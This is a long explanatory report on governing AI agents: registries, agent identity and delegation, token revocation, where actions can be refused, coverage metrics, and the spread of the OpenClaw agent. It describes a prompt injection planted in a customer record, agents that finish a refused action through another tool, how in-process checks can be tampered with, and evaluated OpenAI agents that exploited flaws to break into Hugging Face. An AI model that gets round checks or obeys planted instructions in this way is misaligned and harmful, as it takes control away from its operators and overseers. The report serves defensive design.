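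Kang and Wang's account of what searches hide is also inconsistent. Their table of states describes deprecated agents as "still discoverable but flagged". Their sample code searches the registry and then has the caller check whether each result is "published", so another caller could skip the check. AWS's search leaves out records that nobody has approved, but AWS's *API CreateRegistryRecord*, from the preview version, has no "published" status, only "approved". Two of the six agents had been approved but not published, and an ordinary AWS search would presumably have returned both. Taken literally, the sample code would have rejected all six, because no AWS record could have the status "published".

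Kang and Wang simulated a demotion, using an agent they had never published, and they did not retire an agent. In their design, retirement ends with a separate step that shuts down the agent's runtime, the environment it runs in. That step would stop the agent even if nobody had hidden its registry entry.

A better test would be to hide an agent and then call it at an address the caller already has. Kang and Wang don't report trying this. Caylent, a consultancy that was a launch partner for AWS's registry, explains in *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry* that the registry doesn't pass requests on to agents and that permission to call an agent is separate. A caller that knows the address and still has permission should therefore be able to reach a hidden agent.

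Many callers will know an agent's address even if its registry entry is hidden. On AgentCore the address follows a fixed pattern, so anyone with the agent's AWS identifier can work it out. Caylent suggests that callers keep local copies of search results to save time, and those copies can outlast the entry. Developers also write addresses directly into their programs. Kang and Wang list this among the problems that a registry should solve, but such programs keep working after an organization adopts a registry. Hiding an entry has no effect on an agent that nobody needs to call, such as one that runs every night on a schedule.

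The retailer could still use its catalogue to control access by connecting it to whatever issues credentials. In AWS's launch post, a developer who finds an agent in the registry has to request access through the organisation's own onboarding process before calling it. The retailer could make that process refuse access to agents without an approved entry, and withdraw existing access when a curator deprecates an entry. To stop an agent that runs on a schedule, it would have to apply the same rules to the agent's own credentials for company systems. The six agencies recommend roughly this approach when they advise denying access to agents missing from a trusted registry. These checks would keep an unregistered marketing agent out of the customer records, provided the agent needs its own credentials. The agent on the analyst's laptop doesn't need its own because it uses the analyst's.

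## How agents are given identities and how permission is withdrawn

People often use the word "identity" for several things that a service has to establish separately. When the marketing department's cloud agent requests customer records from the retailer's database, it gives a name, such as "campaign-agent" (identification). It then proves the name is its own, usually with a secret key (authentication). Someone who is allowed to read the records has let the agent use part of that access (delegation). The database then allows or refuses this particular request (authorisation).

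A database can verify which agent is calling without verifying that anyone asked the agent to make the call. It can also accept a request without identifying the sender, as a cinema accepts a ticket. The Decentralized Identity Foundation contrasts asking a caller "Who are you?" with asking for proof that the request is authorised. It argues that systems based on the caller's identity offer few ways to share access, which is what someone delegating to an agent wants to do.

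### One request, from consent to access

The usual standard for delegation online is OAuth, which is behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. It is also the main way to authorise agents that reach their tools through MCP, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). IDPro, an association of identity specialists, recalls that before standards like this were common, websites asked for a user's password, stored it, and logged in as the user to collect whatever data they wanted.

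Suppose a marketing manager wants the cloud agent to read customer records but not change them. The manager clicks a button in the agent's software, which sends the browser to the retailer's login server. The manager signs in there, so the agent never sees the password, and approves a single permission to read customer records. The login server sends the agent's provider a one-time code, and the provider presents the code and its own credential to get an access token.

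The token is a short piece of text. It lists the login server that issued it, the manager, the provider's software, the database it is for, the permission it grants (called the scope) and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The login server signs the token with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the login server can produce it.

The agent attaches the token to each request. The database checks the signature, confirms that the token is for this database and has not expired, and compares the token's scope with the request. This token lets the agent read records but not delete them, and the database rejects it after an hour.

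These checks prove that the login server granted this access and that nobody has altered the terms, but not that the agent is the one using the token. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An extension called DPoP addresses much of this problem by having the agent sign each request with a private key it keeps, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

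Even with DPoP, the database has no information about why the agent is requesting a record. A customer could type an instruction into the notes field of a record, telling any AI that reads it to send all the records to an outside address. If the agent followed it, its next request would still have a valid signature and an unexpired token with the right scope. A narrower scope would limit the damage, and a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer limits than the fixed permissions in traditional tokens. The retailer could use it to restrict the agent to the customers in one campaign, if its database can enforce such a specific rule.

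### Identities for agents that act alone

A user isn't always there to approve access. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that a schedule, an alarm or another agent starts. The retailer's purchasing agent might reorder stock at three in the morning, so it needs its own identity.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives identities to workloads, which are running programs. When the purchasing agent starts, software on its machine checks facts that the agent can't easily fake, such as which system account it runs under and which packaged copy of the program it came from. If these match what an administrator registered, the agent receives a short-lived certificate containing its name. The agent can use the certificate to identify itself to the stock database, so nobody needs to store a password for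 it.

The certificate proves that the caller is the program the administrator registered, running where it should be. It does not identify the person who wanted the order or the model that set the quantity. It is also little use with a supplier that has no reason to trust the retailer's issuing server.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID does a similar job within Entra, Microsoft's login system. The administrator starts with a blueprint, a template that sets the security rules for all agents of one kind, and plans its permissions and metadata before deploying any of the agents. If the retailer runs forty customer-service agents, each can have its own identity while the administrator maintains one template. A token from Entra proves that the retailer's login system recognises the agent and has granted it certain permissions, but not that the agent behaves as its metadata describes. An agent that never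 requests a token from Entra, such as the analyst's, has no Agent ID to disable.

Signed credentials are more useful between companies that share no login system. A testing firm could sign a statement that the marketing agent passed a security test in June. The provider could show it to the retailer, which could check the signature on its own computers. A valid signature proves that the firm made the statement, but not that the test was good or that the provider hasn't changed the model since. It also doesn't show whether the firm has withdrawn the statement, so the retailer would need another way to find that out.

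### Proposals for agent IDs

Many of these identities belong to a program or a product, so thousands of people may be using the same one. Chan and colleagues, in their 2025 work on infrastructure for agents, propose IDs for agent instances. An instance is an agent running for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. If a malicious web page hijacked one customer's shopping assistant, a shop could use the instance ID to block only that assistant. A shop that sees only the product's name has to block every customer's assistant or none.

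The ID would hold other information, such as an identity binding that links the instance to a responsible person or company. It could also hold certifications, which are claims about the instance that someone can verify and later revoke. A certification might cover what data the agent collects, which tools it can use, or how much it may do without approval.

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), compares these IDs to those that distinguish one Boeing 747 from another. An investigator could use an ID to find out whom to question after an incident, and a service could use it to find someone able to shut down a malfunctioning system. The paper suggests using IDs first where AI systems could do the most damage, such as where they make financial transactions or contact people.

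*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to what a company could build now, because it extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. The system uses three tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and one that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A service can then see that the user and the agent are different parties, which an ordinary login would not show. The paper also proposes translating instructions in everyday language into access rules that people can audit. Some instructions will translate badly, such as "Don't spend too much", which has no obvious equivalent in a database's permissions.

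The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, covers similar topics in its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper describes existing ways to secure today's agents, but treats delegated authority and identities for highly autonomous agents as unsolved problems.

Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are "only useful if other parties can recognize them", whereas tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions can help the first company that adopts them. A shop that receives an ID from an unfamiliar issuer can treat the agent as anonymous or turn it away, but it could do the same if the agent had no ID.

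Recognising agents is hard even for organisations that want to cooperate. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reported an official, Doug Cossa, as saying that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities. The standards are unsettled too. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both named AAuth. One would extend OAuth, while the other takes a rather different approach. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a third effort called AIMS.

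Even if agent IDs were universally recognized, a shop that serves people would have to accept visitors without one, so an agent could leave its ID off and try to pass as a person. IDs are therefore most useful to agents that benefit from showing who they are, perhaps because a shop gives identified agents better access. The same applies to agents that sign their web requests. An ID can also get lost. Chan and colleagues note that people can strip identifying metadata from content and may be able to remove watermarks.

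Identifying agents also raises privacy concerns for their users. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), written after an IETF meeting where identifying agents was a recurring theme, Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents and what this implies for the people the agents represent. If every shop recognised the same permanent ID, the shops could combine their records of one person's purchases. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only to authorised parties, or that the ID could reveal only that some real person is responsible. The second option protects privacy better, but a shop with a complaint would have nobody to contact.

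### How long a withdrawn permission still works

Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission so that services stop accepting it. How quickly they stop depends on what they check. Suppose the marketing manager notices the cloud agent doing something wrong and withdraws its permission just after the login server has issued a token that is valid for 60 minutes. The agent takes 20 actions a minute. If the database checks only the signature, scope and expiry, it will accept the token for almost another hour, and the agent can take up to

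$$20 \times 60 = 1{,}200$$

more actions. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half that, or 600. A person who took one action a minute could take at most 60.

Alternatively, the database can check with the login server on every request that the token is still valid. These invented figures assume that the login server records the withdrawal immediately.

| What the service checks | Longest delay | Most actions after withdrawal |
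|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| Expiry only, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Revocation, reusing each answer for 1 minute | 1 minute | 20 |
| Revocation on every request | Almost none | None, except any already under way |

A service that checks only a token's expiry doesn't have to query the login server on every request. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a chapter on the login software Keycloak, explains that applications can check tokens locally, but may then accept a token after its session has ended. With 500 agents as busy as this one, checking every request with the server would mean 10,000 extra queries a minute. If the server went down, the database would have to refuse everyone or accept tokens it couldn't check. For organisations that aren't ready for real-time revocation, IDPro recommends considering short-lived tokens with narrow scopes.

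Short-lived access tokens help only if the login server also stops renewing them. A login server often issues a second, longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, so that users don't have to sign in every five minutes. The agent's software exchanges the refresh token for new access tokens. If an administrator cancels the access token but not the refresh token, the agent can regain access in seconds.

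An employee may also have tokens with several apps and agents, and an administrator in an emergency may not know about all of them. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) drafts a standard way for a security tool to ask a login server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This would also disconnect every harmless app, but the retailer might accept that in an emergency. The request goes to the login server, so a database that checks only expiry would still accept an unexpired token. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, a single layer that would revoke access consistently across different agent protocols. That layer could not revoke access to services that never connected to it.

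All of these figures start from the moment the manager withdraws permission. If the manager takes three hours to notice the problem, the agent has already taken 3,600 actions, three times as many as the slowest check in the table would add. For many organisations, noticing problems sooner will probably matter more than moving from five-minute tokens to a check on every request.

Some of what an agent can do never depended on the token. The marketing agent keeps the customer records it has already copied, and it can still read public web pages and use any service that needs no login. An agent on a laptop can still open local files, because the operating system controls access to those. Revoking one credential also leaves others working, including any separate credentials held by the agent's helper agents and scheduled scripts, and any API key the agent has found in a configuration file. NIST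 warns that agents may find and use abandoned credentials even when their own permissions are narrow.

### When the agent uses its user's session

The controls above work best when an agent has its own credential, but the analyst's agent doesn't have one. When the analyst logs in to the retailer's sales system, the system gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request so that the analyst doesn't have to keep signing in. An agent that operates the browser clicks and types within the same session, so its requests have the same cookie and come from the same laptop and network address. The sales system identifies the user by the cookie, so it attributes the agent's requests to the analyst.

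Stronger authentication doesn't help much. The analyst may have logged in with a fingerprint, but that happened before the agent started. Binding the session to a key on the laptop, as DPoP does for tokens, would stop a thief from using a copied cookie on another machine, but the agent could still act because the browser signs its requests along with the analyst's.

The sales system also has no record of any delegation. The analyst may have told the agent only to summarise last month's sales, but that limit exists only in the instruction, and the session allows everything the analyst's account allows. The retailer can end the session, but that also logs the analyst out, and the agent can continue once the analyst logs back in. Disabling the account keeps the agent out of the sales system for longer, but it keeps the analyst out too.

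People also give agents their passwords, which NIST describes as a common pattern. This is worse in one respect, because the agent can start new sessions without the user. Ending a session therefore achieves little until the user changes the password. Agents can also ask for passwords while they work, through an MCP feature for requesting information from a person, despite the protocol's warning against using it for sensitive information.

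The sales system could require fresh proof that a person is present before risky actions, such as having the analyst touch a security key before exporting the customer list. This seems worthwhile for rare, serious actions, but if the requests come too often, people start approving them without reading. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until they accept one. Even a careful analyst may believe the prompt is for something else, so a touch proves only that somebody was at the laptop.

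The problem is harder for the retailer's online shop, where the agents belong to customers. NIST writes that businesses have "little to no control" over these agents' identities and may struggle to tell the agents from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is exploring credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also reports broad agreement that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

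### NIST's work on agent identity

In a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth and colleagues propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The NCCoE, which builds example security systems from commercial products, took comments on the paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. An administrator could use SCIM to remove an agent's account from every connected system at once, though SCIM doesn't handle authentication.

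Booth and colleagues devote much of the paper to questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to grant an agent the minimum access it needs if nobody can predict what it will have to do. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

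On 17 February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity as the three areas of work. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the guidelines will be voluntary.

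The same centre had asked separately for advice on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that several respondents wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. One of them was Okta, which sells identity software and would benefit from such requirements. The institute also found that respondents generally agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

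NIST has since published guidance in stages, starting with the August blog post on old identity problems. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. By mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announced a summary of the comments but still listed the project as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST does not appear to have published the practice guide the project is supposed to produce.

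The first phase of the project covers agents inside organisations and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources". Booth and colleagues explain that people can have more control over internal agents and the systems they access. This is a sensible place for a laboratory to start, since it can issue credentials to its own agents and test what happens when it revokes them. The guidance could help the retailer with its purchasing agent, and perhaps with the marketing agent if the provider cooperates. It won't cover the customer's agent, which logs in to the online shop with the customer's password, although Booth and colleagues say later phases could address public-facing and individual agents.

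## Where an agent's actions can be refused

Withdrawing a credential stops an agent only if something checks the credential before the agent acts. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described how to make such a check reliable. His "reference monitor" examines every attempt by a program to use a resource, such as a file, and refuses any attempt the rules don't allow. The program must be unable to bypass or alter the check, and the check must be small and simple enough for people to verify that it works. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "complete mediation", the rule that every access must pass a check, among their principles for secure design.

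Anderson's test is about the program, but an agent also has an operator. If the analyst runs an agent in a locked-down environment on a personal laptop, the agent may be unable to escape, but the analyst can remove the restrictions at any time. The restrictions protect the analyst and give the retailer no control. It therefore matters who controls each enforcement point, as well as how well it works.

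| Where a check can be | Who holds it | What reaches it | Agents that never pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Nothing separately, since the model applies them to itself | Agents whose prompts someone else writes |
| The agent's own program | Its developer, or the deployer who configures it | Calls to tools that have a check | Agents built on other software |
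| A gateway in front of tools | The organisation that runs the gateway | Calls to the tools behind it | Agents that nobody has connected to it |
| The operating system | The machine's administrator | Use of files, programs and connections on that machine | Agents on other machines |
| The network exit | The network's owner | Outgoing connections, often with encrypted contents | Agents on other networks |
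| The credential issuer | Whoever runs the login server | Requests for credentials | Agents that use a person's open session or outside accounts |
| The service acted on | The service's operator | Every action on that service | Agents that use other services |
| The model provider | The company that runs the model | Prompts and the model's replies | Agents that use another provider or their own copy of a model |
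| The computing provider | The company that rents out the machine | Use of processors, storage and network | Agents on their operators' own hardware |

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell the model what it must not do. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such instructions fail all three of Anderson's requirements. The model might not follow them. They arrive in the same input as the web pages and files the agent reads, so hostile text in a page can override them. Nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond.

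In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 14 let users write policies. These policies are usually files of plain-language rules that the agent interprets for itself. Wang, Li and Tian call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared prompt instructions with an outside software check in a system for companies that share trade documents. When the prompt told the model to protect certain fields, those fields still reached the model in all 105 cases, but they reached it in none when software applied the same rule to each tool's results. The first result was almost inevitable, because an instruction can take effect only after the model has received the data. The software protected only the fields that the rule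 named, so sensitive values elsewhere in the documents got through in all seven cases that tested this.

In a study that Lee and Lee cite, agents made unauthorised tool calls 48.5–68.5% of the time when only the prompt limited them, and 4–37% of the time when the prompt also listed the tools they could use. The rate was zero when a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the agent's view.

Instructions can still be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a report that Lee and Lee cite, OpenAI's production software and system prompt, which were absent from the evaluation, can cut the agents' measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. They make harmful attempts less frequent but don't stop the attempts that remain.

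### Checks inside the agent's own program

An agent's software can also check each tool call before carrying it out. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists several coding agents that support hooks, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Hooks are a deployer's own code that runs at set moments and can block an action.

Li and colleagues tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that checks often covered one tool rather than the whole program. In one test, a tool refused an action, but in four of five runs the model completed it with a different tool. Complete mediation requires checking an action's effect, whichever tool produces it. One product also reported that it had stopped a background task while the task's process kept running.

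Some products have a second model review risky actions. When Li and colleagues made the reviewing model fail, for example by having it return an empty reply, the two products they tested blocked the action every time. But the reviewing model's input includes text the agent wrote, and Li and colleagues did not test whether that text could get a harmful action approved.

The dispute over Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is about whether a check can be reliable when it runs in the same process as the agent, meaning the same running program with the same area of memory. The toolkit is a free set of packages that developers add to their agents. Its policy engine checks each action against written rules in less than a tenth of a millisecond. When it launched the toolkit in April, Microsoft (2026) compared the engine to a kernel, the core of an operating system, which ordinary programs cannot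 alter.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the engine lacks this protection. Because the agent and the engine share a process, a compromised agent could tamper with the rules or bypass them. The paper proposes a rival design, but Microsoft describes the same facts in its own documents. A company blog post from May says the toolkit adds governance "in the same process". Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" rather than operating-system isolation, and recommends adding containers and network policies to catch attempts to escape. These statements were public by May, four months before the paper, so they explain the design and are not a reply to the criticism.

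Anderson's requirements support Zou and colleagues' position, though how much this matters depends on the agent. A model that can act only through tool requests checked by the engine has no direct access to the engine's memory, but an agent that runs its own code in the engine's process, or loads code from strangers, might have it. The toolkit therefore seems a reasonable defence against a well-built agent's mistakes but a weak one against a compromised agent.

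The rival design works only if the agent has no other route to models, tools or stored data, and Zou and colleagues leave deployers to ensure this. They also haven't formally verified their security claims. Neither product limits an agent whose operator hasn't installed it.

### Gateways, operating systems and network exits

A gateway runs separately from the agent, so the agent cannot normally alter it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one that every tool call must pass through. The gateway adds to the database's own permission checks and refuses an action if it cannot record its evidence for the decision.

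The difficulty is making sure every call goes through the gateway. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, assume that any consequential action is evaluated first, which is what a company would most need to establish. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) acknowledges that its checks extend only as far as its connectors, the software that links the gateway to each tool. The retailer can force calls to its customer database through the gateway by having the database accept no other connections, but it can't do this for a supplier's website.

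A gateway may also have no record of what a tool does after receiving a request. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that many MCP servers, which provide tools, run on the agent's machine with all its privileges. It proposes running each server in a restricted environment with a declared list of permissions, as phones do with apps. The paper's software drafted these lists from the source code of popular servers, and developers who replied judged 80.9% of them correct as drafted. The restrictions stopped most attacks in tests and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

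Even a check that every action must go through can approve a harmful sequence of actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may read a database and send Slack messages. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and Microsoft's toolkit would allow both steps. A gateway that judges each call separately would also allow them.

The operating system can enforce broader limits, because a program normally needs it to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A sandbox uses these controls to confine an agent to certain resources. Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three of Anderson's requirements. However, the operating system has little information about an action's purpose. It can block all connections to the email server but can't distinguish a routine email from one that promises a customer a refund.

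Whether an agent comes with a sandbox depends on the product. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026:

| Isolation | Products |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI |
| Sandbox that the user can turn on | Claude Code |
| Containers or similar environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent |
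| Depends on where the user runs it, with none on the user's own machine by default | Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

The lack of a sandbox can be deliberate. Pi's developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the agent's program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Product descriptions can be misunderstood in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 products let users set limits, such as which folders an agent may use. A buyer needs to ask what enforces these limits, because one product could enforce them through the operating system while another only states them in the prompt.

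Where traffic leaves its network, an organisation can refuse connections to places an agent has no reason to contact. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test environment that forces all outgoing traffic through a proxy, which allows only 205 web domains. Before an agent starts, software tries both forbidden and permitted actions to confirm that only the permitted ones work. If a test fails, the researchers discard the environment and create a new one. A company could use the same routine for agents it hosts.

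An agent's boundary also includes the services that its network exit permits. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

### Checks that other parties hold

A credential issuer can refuse to give an agent access, but it relies on the services that accept the credential to enforce any withdrawal.

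The service has an advantage over every other enforcement point because any action on the service has to reach it. The retailer's sales system can refuse to export a customer list even if nobody has discovered the agent that asked for it. But a service often has little context for the decision, especially if it is a website that customers' agents visit.

A model provider has much more context. For a typical agent, it sees the instructions, each action the model chooses and the results that the agent's software sends back. It can refuse a request or close the account, which prevents the model from choosing further actions. But it doesn't have the retailer's rules, so it may be unable to tell whether this analyst is allowed to export that list. It also can't stop scripts that the agent has left running or prevent the user from switching to another provider.

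*Beyond Training* (2026) classifies twenty ways to govern models while they are in use. Seven intervene in what the system does. The other thirteen provide evidence about the system or assurance that the evidence can be trusted, so most of the twenty methods offer something closer to visibility than to control.

A computing provider can shut down the machine on which an agent runs, but this also stops everything else on the machine and leaves copies of the agent running on other machines. The provider can also learn little about which action an agent is about to take from ordinary records of processor and network use.

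### How much of the risk an enforcement point covers

To see how far its control extends, an organisation can count the agents that each enforcement point covers. Suppose the retailer has 100 agents, the total estimated earlier, and knows about 76. Of these, 50 use credentials that the company issued, and 30 of the 50 send their actions through a gateway that can refuse them. (These numbers are invented.)

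| Agents | Number | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with company credentials and behind the gateway | 30 | Refuse individual actions and revoke access |
| Known, with company credentials only | 20 | Revoke access to company systems |
| Known, with neither | 26 | Ask the owner to stop the agent, or block it at a service |
| Unknown | 24 | Block it only through rules that apply to everyone |

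The retailer could truthfully report 76%, 50% or 30%, depending on whether it meant visibility, revocable access or the ability to refuse individual actions. None of these figures reflects how much damage the agents could do, because an agent that can pay suppliers counts the same as one that looks up opening hours.

A better measure gives each agent a weight, $w_i$, for its reach. This might be the most money it could spend in a day or the number of customer records it could change. Let $c_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is behind the gateway and 0 if it isn't. The gateway's share of the total reach is then

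$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If all agents have equal reach, $C$ is 30%. If the 30 agents behind the gateway have, on average, $r$ times the reach of the other 70, then

$$C = \frac{0.3r}{0.3r + 0.7}$$

| Average reach of agents behind the gateway, compared with the others | Share by count | Share by reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 30% | 81% |
| The same | 30% | 30% |
| One tenth as much | 30% | 4% |

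The retailer could get 81% if it put its purchasing and finance agents behind the gateway and the others mostly drafted product descriptions. It would get 4% if it started with simple agents because they were easy to connect, and left the purchasing agents for later. A single agent can also change the result. If 99 agents have a reach of 1 and one agent outside the gateway has a reach of 200, the gateway covers 30/299 of the total reach, or about 10%.

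The retailer can't measure the reach of the 24 agents it hasn't found. In the 81% case, they have the same small reach as the other agents outside the gateway. If instead they had as much reach as those behind it, the share would be

$$\frac{30 \times 10}{30 \times 10 + 46 \times 1 + 24 \times 10} \approx 51\%$$

An unseen agent using a senior employee's account might well have that much reach, so the retailer should report a range rather than one figure.

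An agent may be only partly behind the gateway. If it can spend money through the gateway but also has direct access to a supplier's website, $c_i$ should be a fraction. If half the reach of the 30 agents bypassed the gateway in this way, the 81% figure would fall to about 41%.

The retailer could wait to count an agent as covered until the gateway has refused a harmless test action that the rules forbid. Installing a control should not be enough. Microsoft warns that if a developer adds its toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed".

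Risk depends on how likely an agent is to misuse its access as well as on its reach. An approved agent with careful developers may be safer than a home-made script with the same permissions. The retailer could multiply each weight by an estimated likelihood of misuse, but these estimates would mostly be guesses, so it may be more useful to see how much the result changes under different guesses.

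The retailer can also improve coverage by reducing the reach of agents that aren't connected to the gateway. In the 4% case, cutting the reach of the other 70 agents by 90% would raise the gateway's share to 30%. More importantly, it would reduce the total reach of all 100 agents by 86%. The retailer can make some of these cuts by narrowing the credentials it issued. For agents it hasn't found, it can limit what any account may export or spend in its own systems, although those limits will also apply to employees who use the accounts.

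## Agents on employees' devices and on downloadable models

When an agent runs on an employee's laptop, much of what it does never passes through a company server. OpenClaw is the best-known agent of this kind. It launched in November 2025 and was called Clawdbot and Moltbot for a while. It is free and open source, so anyone can download and change it.

Suppose the analyst messages OpenClaw from a phone to ask for last month's sales figures. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, describes OpenClaw as a program that runs in the background on the user's device and takes instructions mainly through messaging apps. OpenClaw passes the request to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a spreadsheet, until it has an answer to send to the phone. The model can run on a provider's servers or on the laptop.

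Microsoft notes that OpenClaw, like other local agents, runs with its user's permissions. It can therefore open the analyst's files and use logins on the machine. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT desktop app that has no cloud permissions of its own but can reach stored files, servers and an encryption key through its user's AWS account.

An agent can also keep changes between runs, in its settings or in scheduled tasks, according to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026). Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", many of which are code that strangers have published. Bitdefender, a security company, found several malicious campaigns on ClawHub, the public registry for skills. The analyst also has to maintain and update OpenClaw, which one company would do on a managed platform.

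### How far OpenClaw has spread

Early in 2026, Bitdefender reported that OpenClaw had more than 160,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub and two million visitors in a week. These figures measure interest more than use. Bitdefender also found, from its security software on business computers, that employees had installed hundreds of agents, often with a single command. This is good evidence that employees install agents on work computers, but without the number of machines checked, it can't show how common the practice is.

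Most other figures count installations that strangers can reach over the internet. OpenClaw's control page is normally reachable only from the machine it runs on, as Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) explains. Some users expose it by mistake, others deliberately so they can reach their agent from elsewhere. A researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation. Censys, which scans the internet, found 21,639 on 31 January. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard had found over 135,000 by 12 February, according to Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

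Published counts of OpenClaw installations don't reliably show growth because the scans use different methods. For the end of March, longform.social (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070, while *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000, nearly eight times as many. Some scans count only machines whose replies name the software, while others recognise it from less direct signs. Some cover a single day and others a longer period. All of them miss installations that keep the default setting, so they are a poor guide to how many employees use OpenClaw at work.

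If an agent's control page is exposed, a stranger can have more power over the agent than the user's employer does. MITRE classifies the January finding as a case that led to stolen credentials and let outsiders run commands. The employer could find the same page with a scan, but it probably couldn't tell that the agent belonged to one of its analysts.

### What companies and governments restricted in 2026

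In February, three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told employees that they were restricting OpenClaw. Kakao's notice covered "our internal network and work devices" (quoted in Financial News, 2026), which are the places where Kakao can enforce a ban. But Kakao lets OpenClaw users connect to its public platform of tools, which includes its calendar and maps, according to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw*.

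China's restrictions went further. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources. Some notices only required prior approval. Others banned OpenClaw from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

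A bank can enforce the phone ban only on its own network, and a ban on a soldier's family depends almost entirely on the family obeying it. Some employees also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that someone could check the device and perhaps remove the software, but this works only if employees are willing to admit they installed it.

Other parts of the Chinese state were encouraging OpenClaw at the same time. Local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies building on it. Tencent and Alibaba released versions that users could install with one click.

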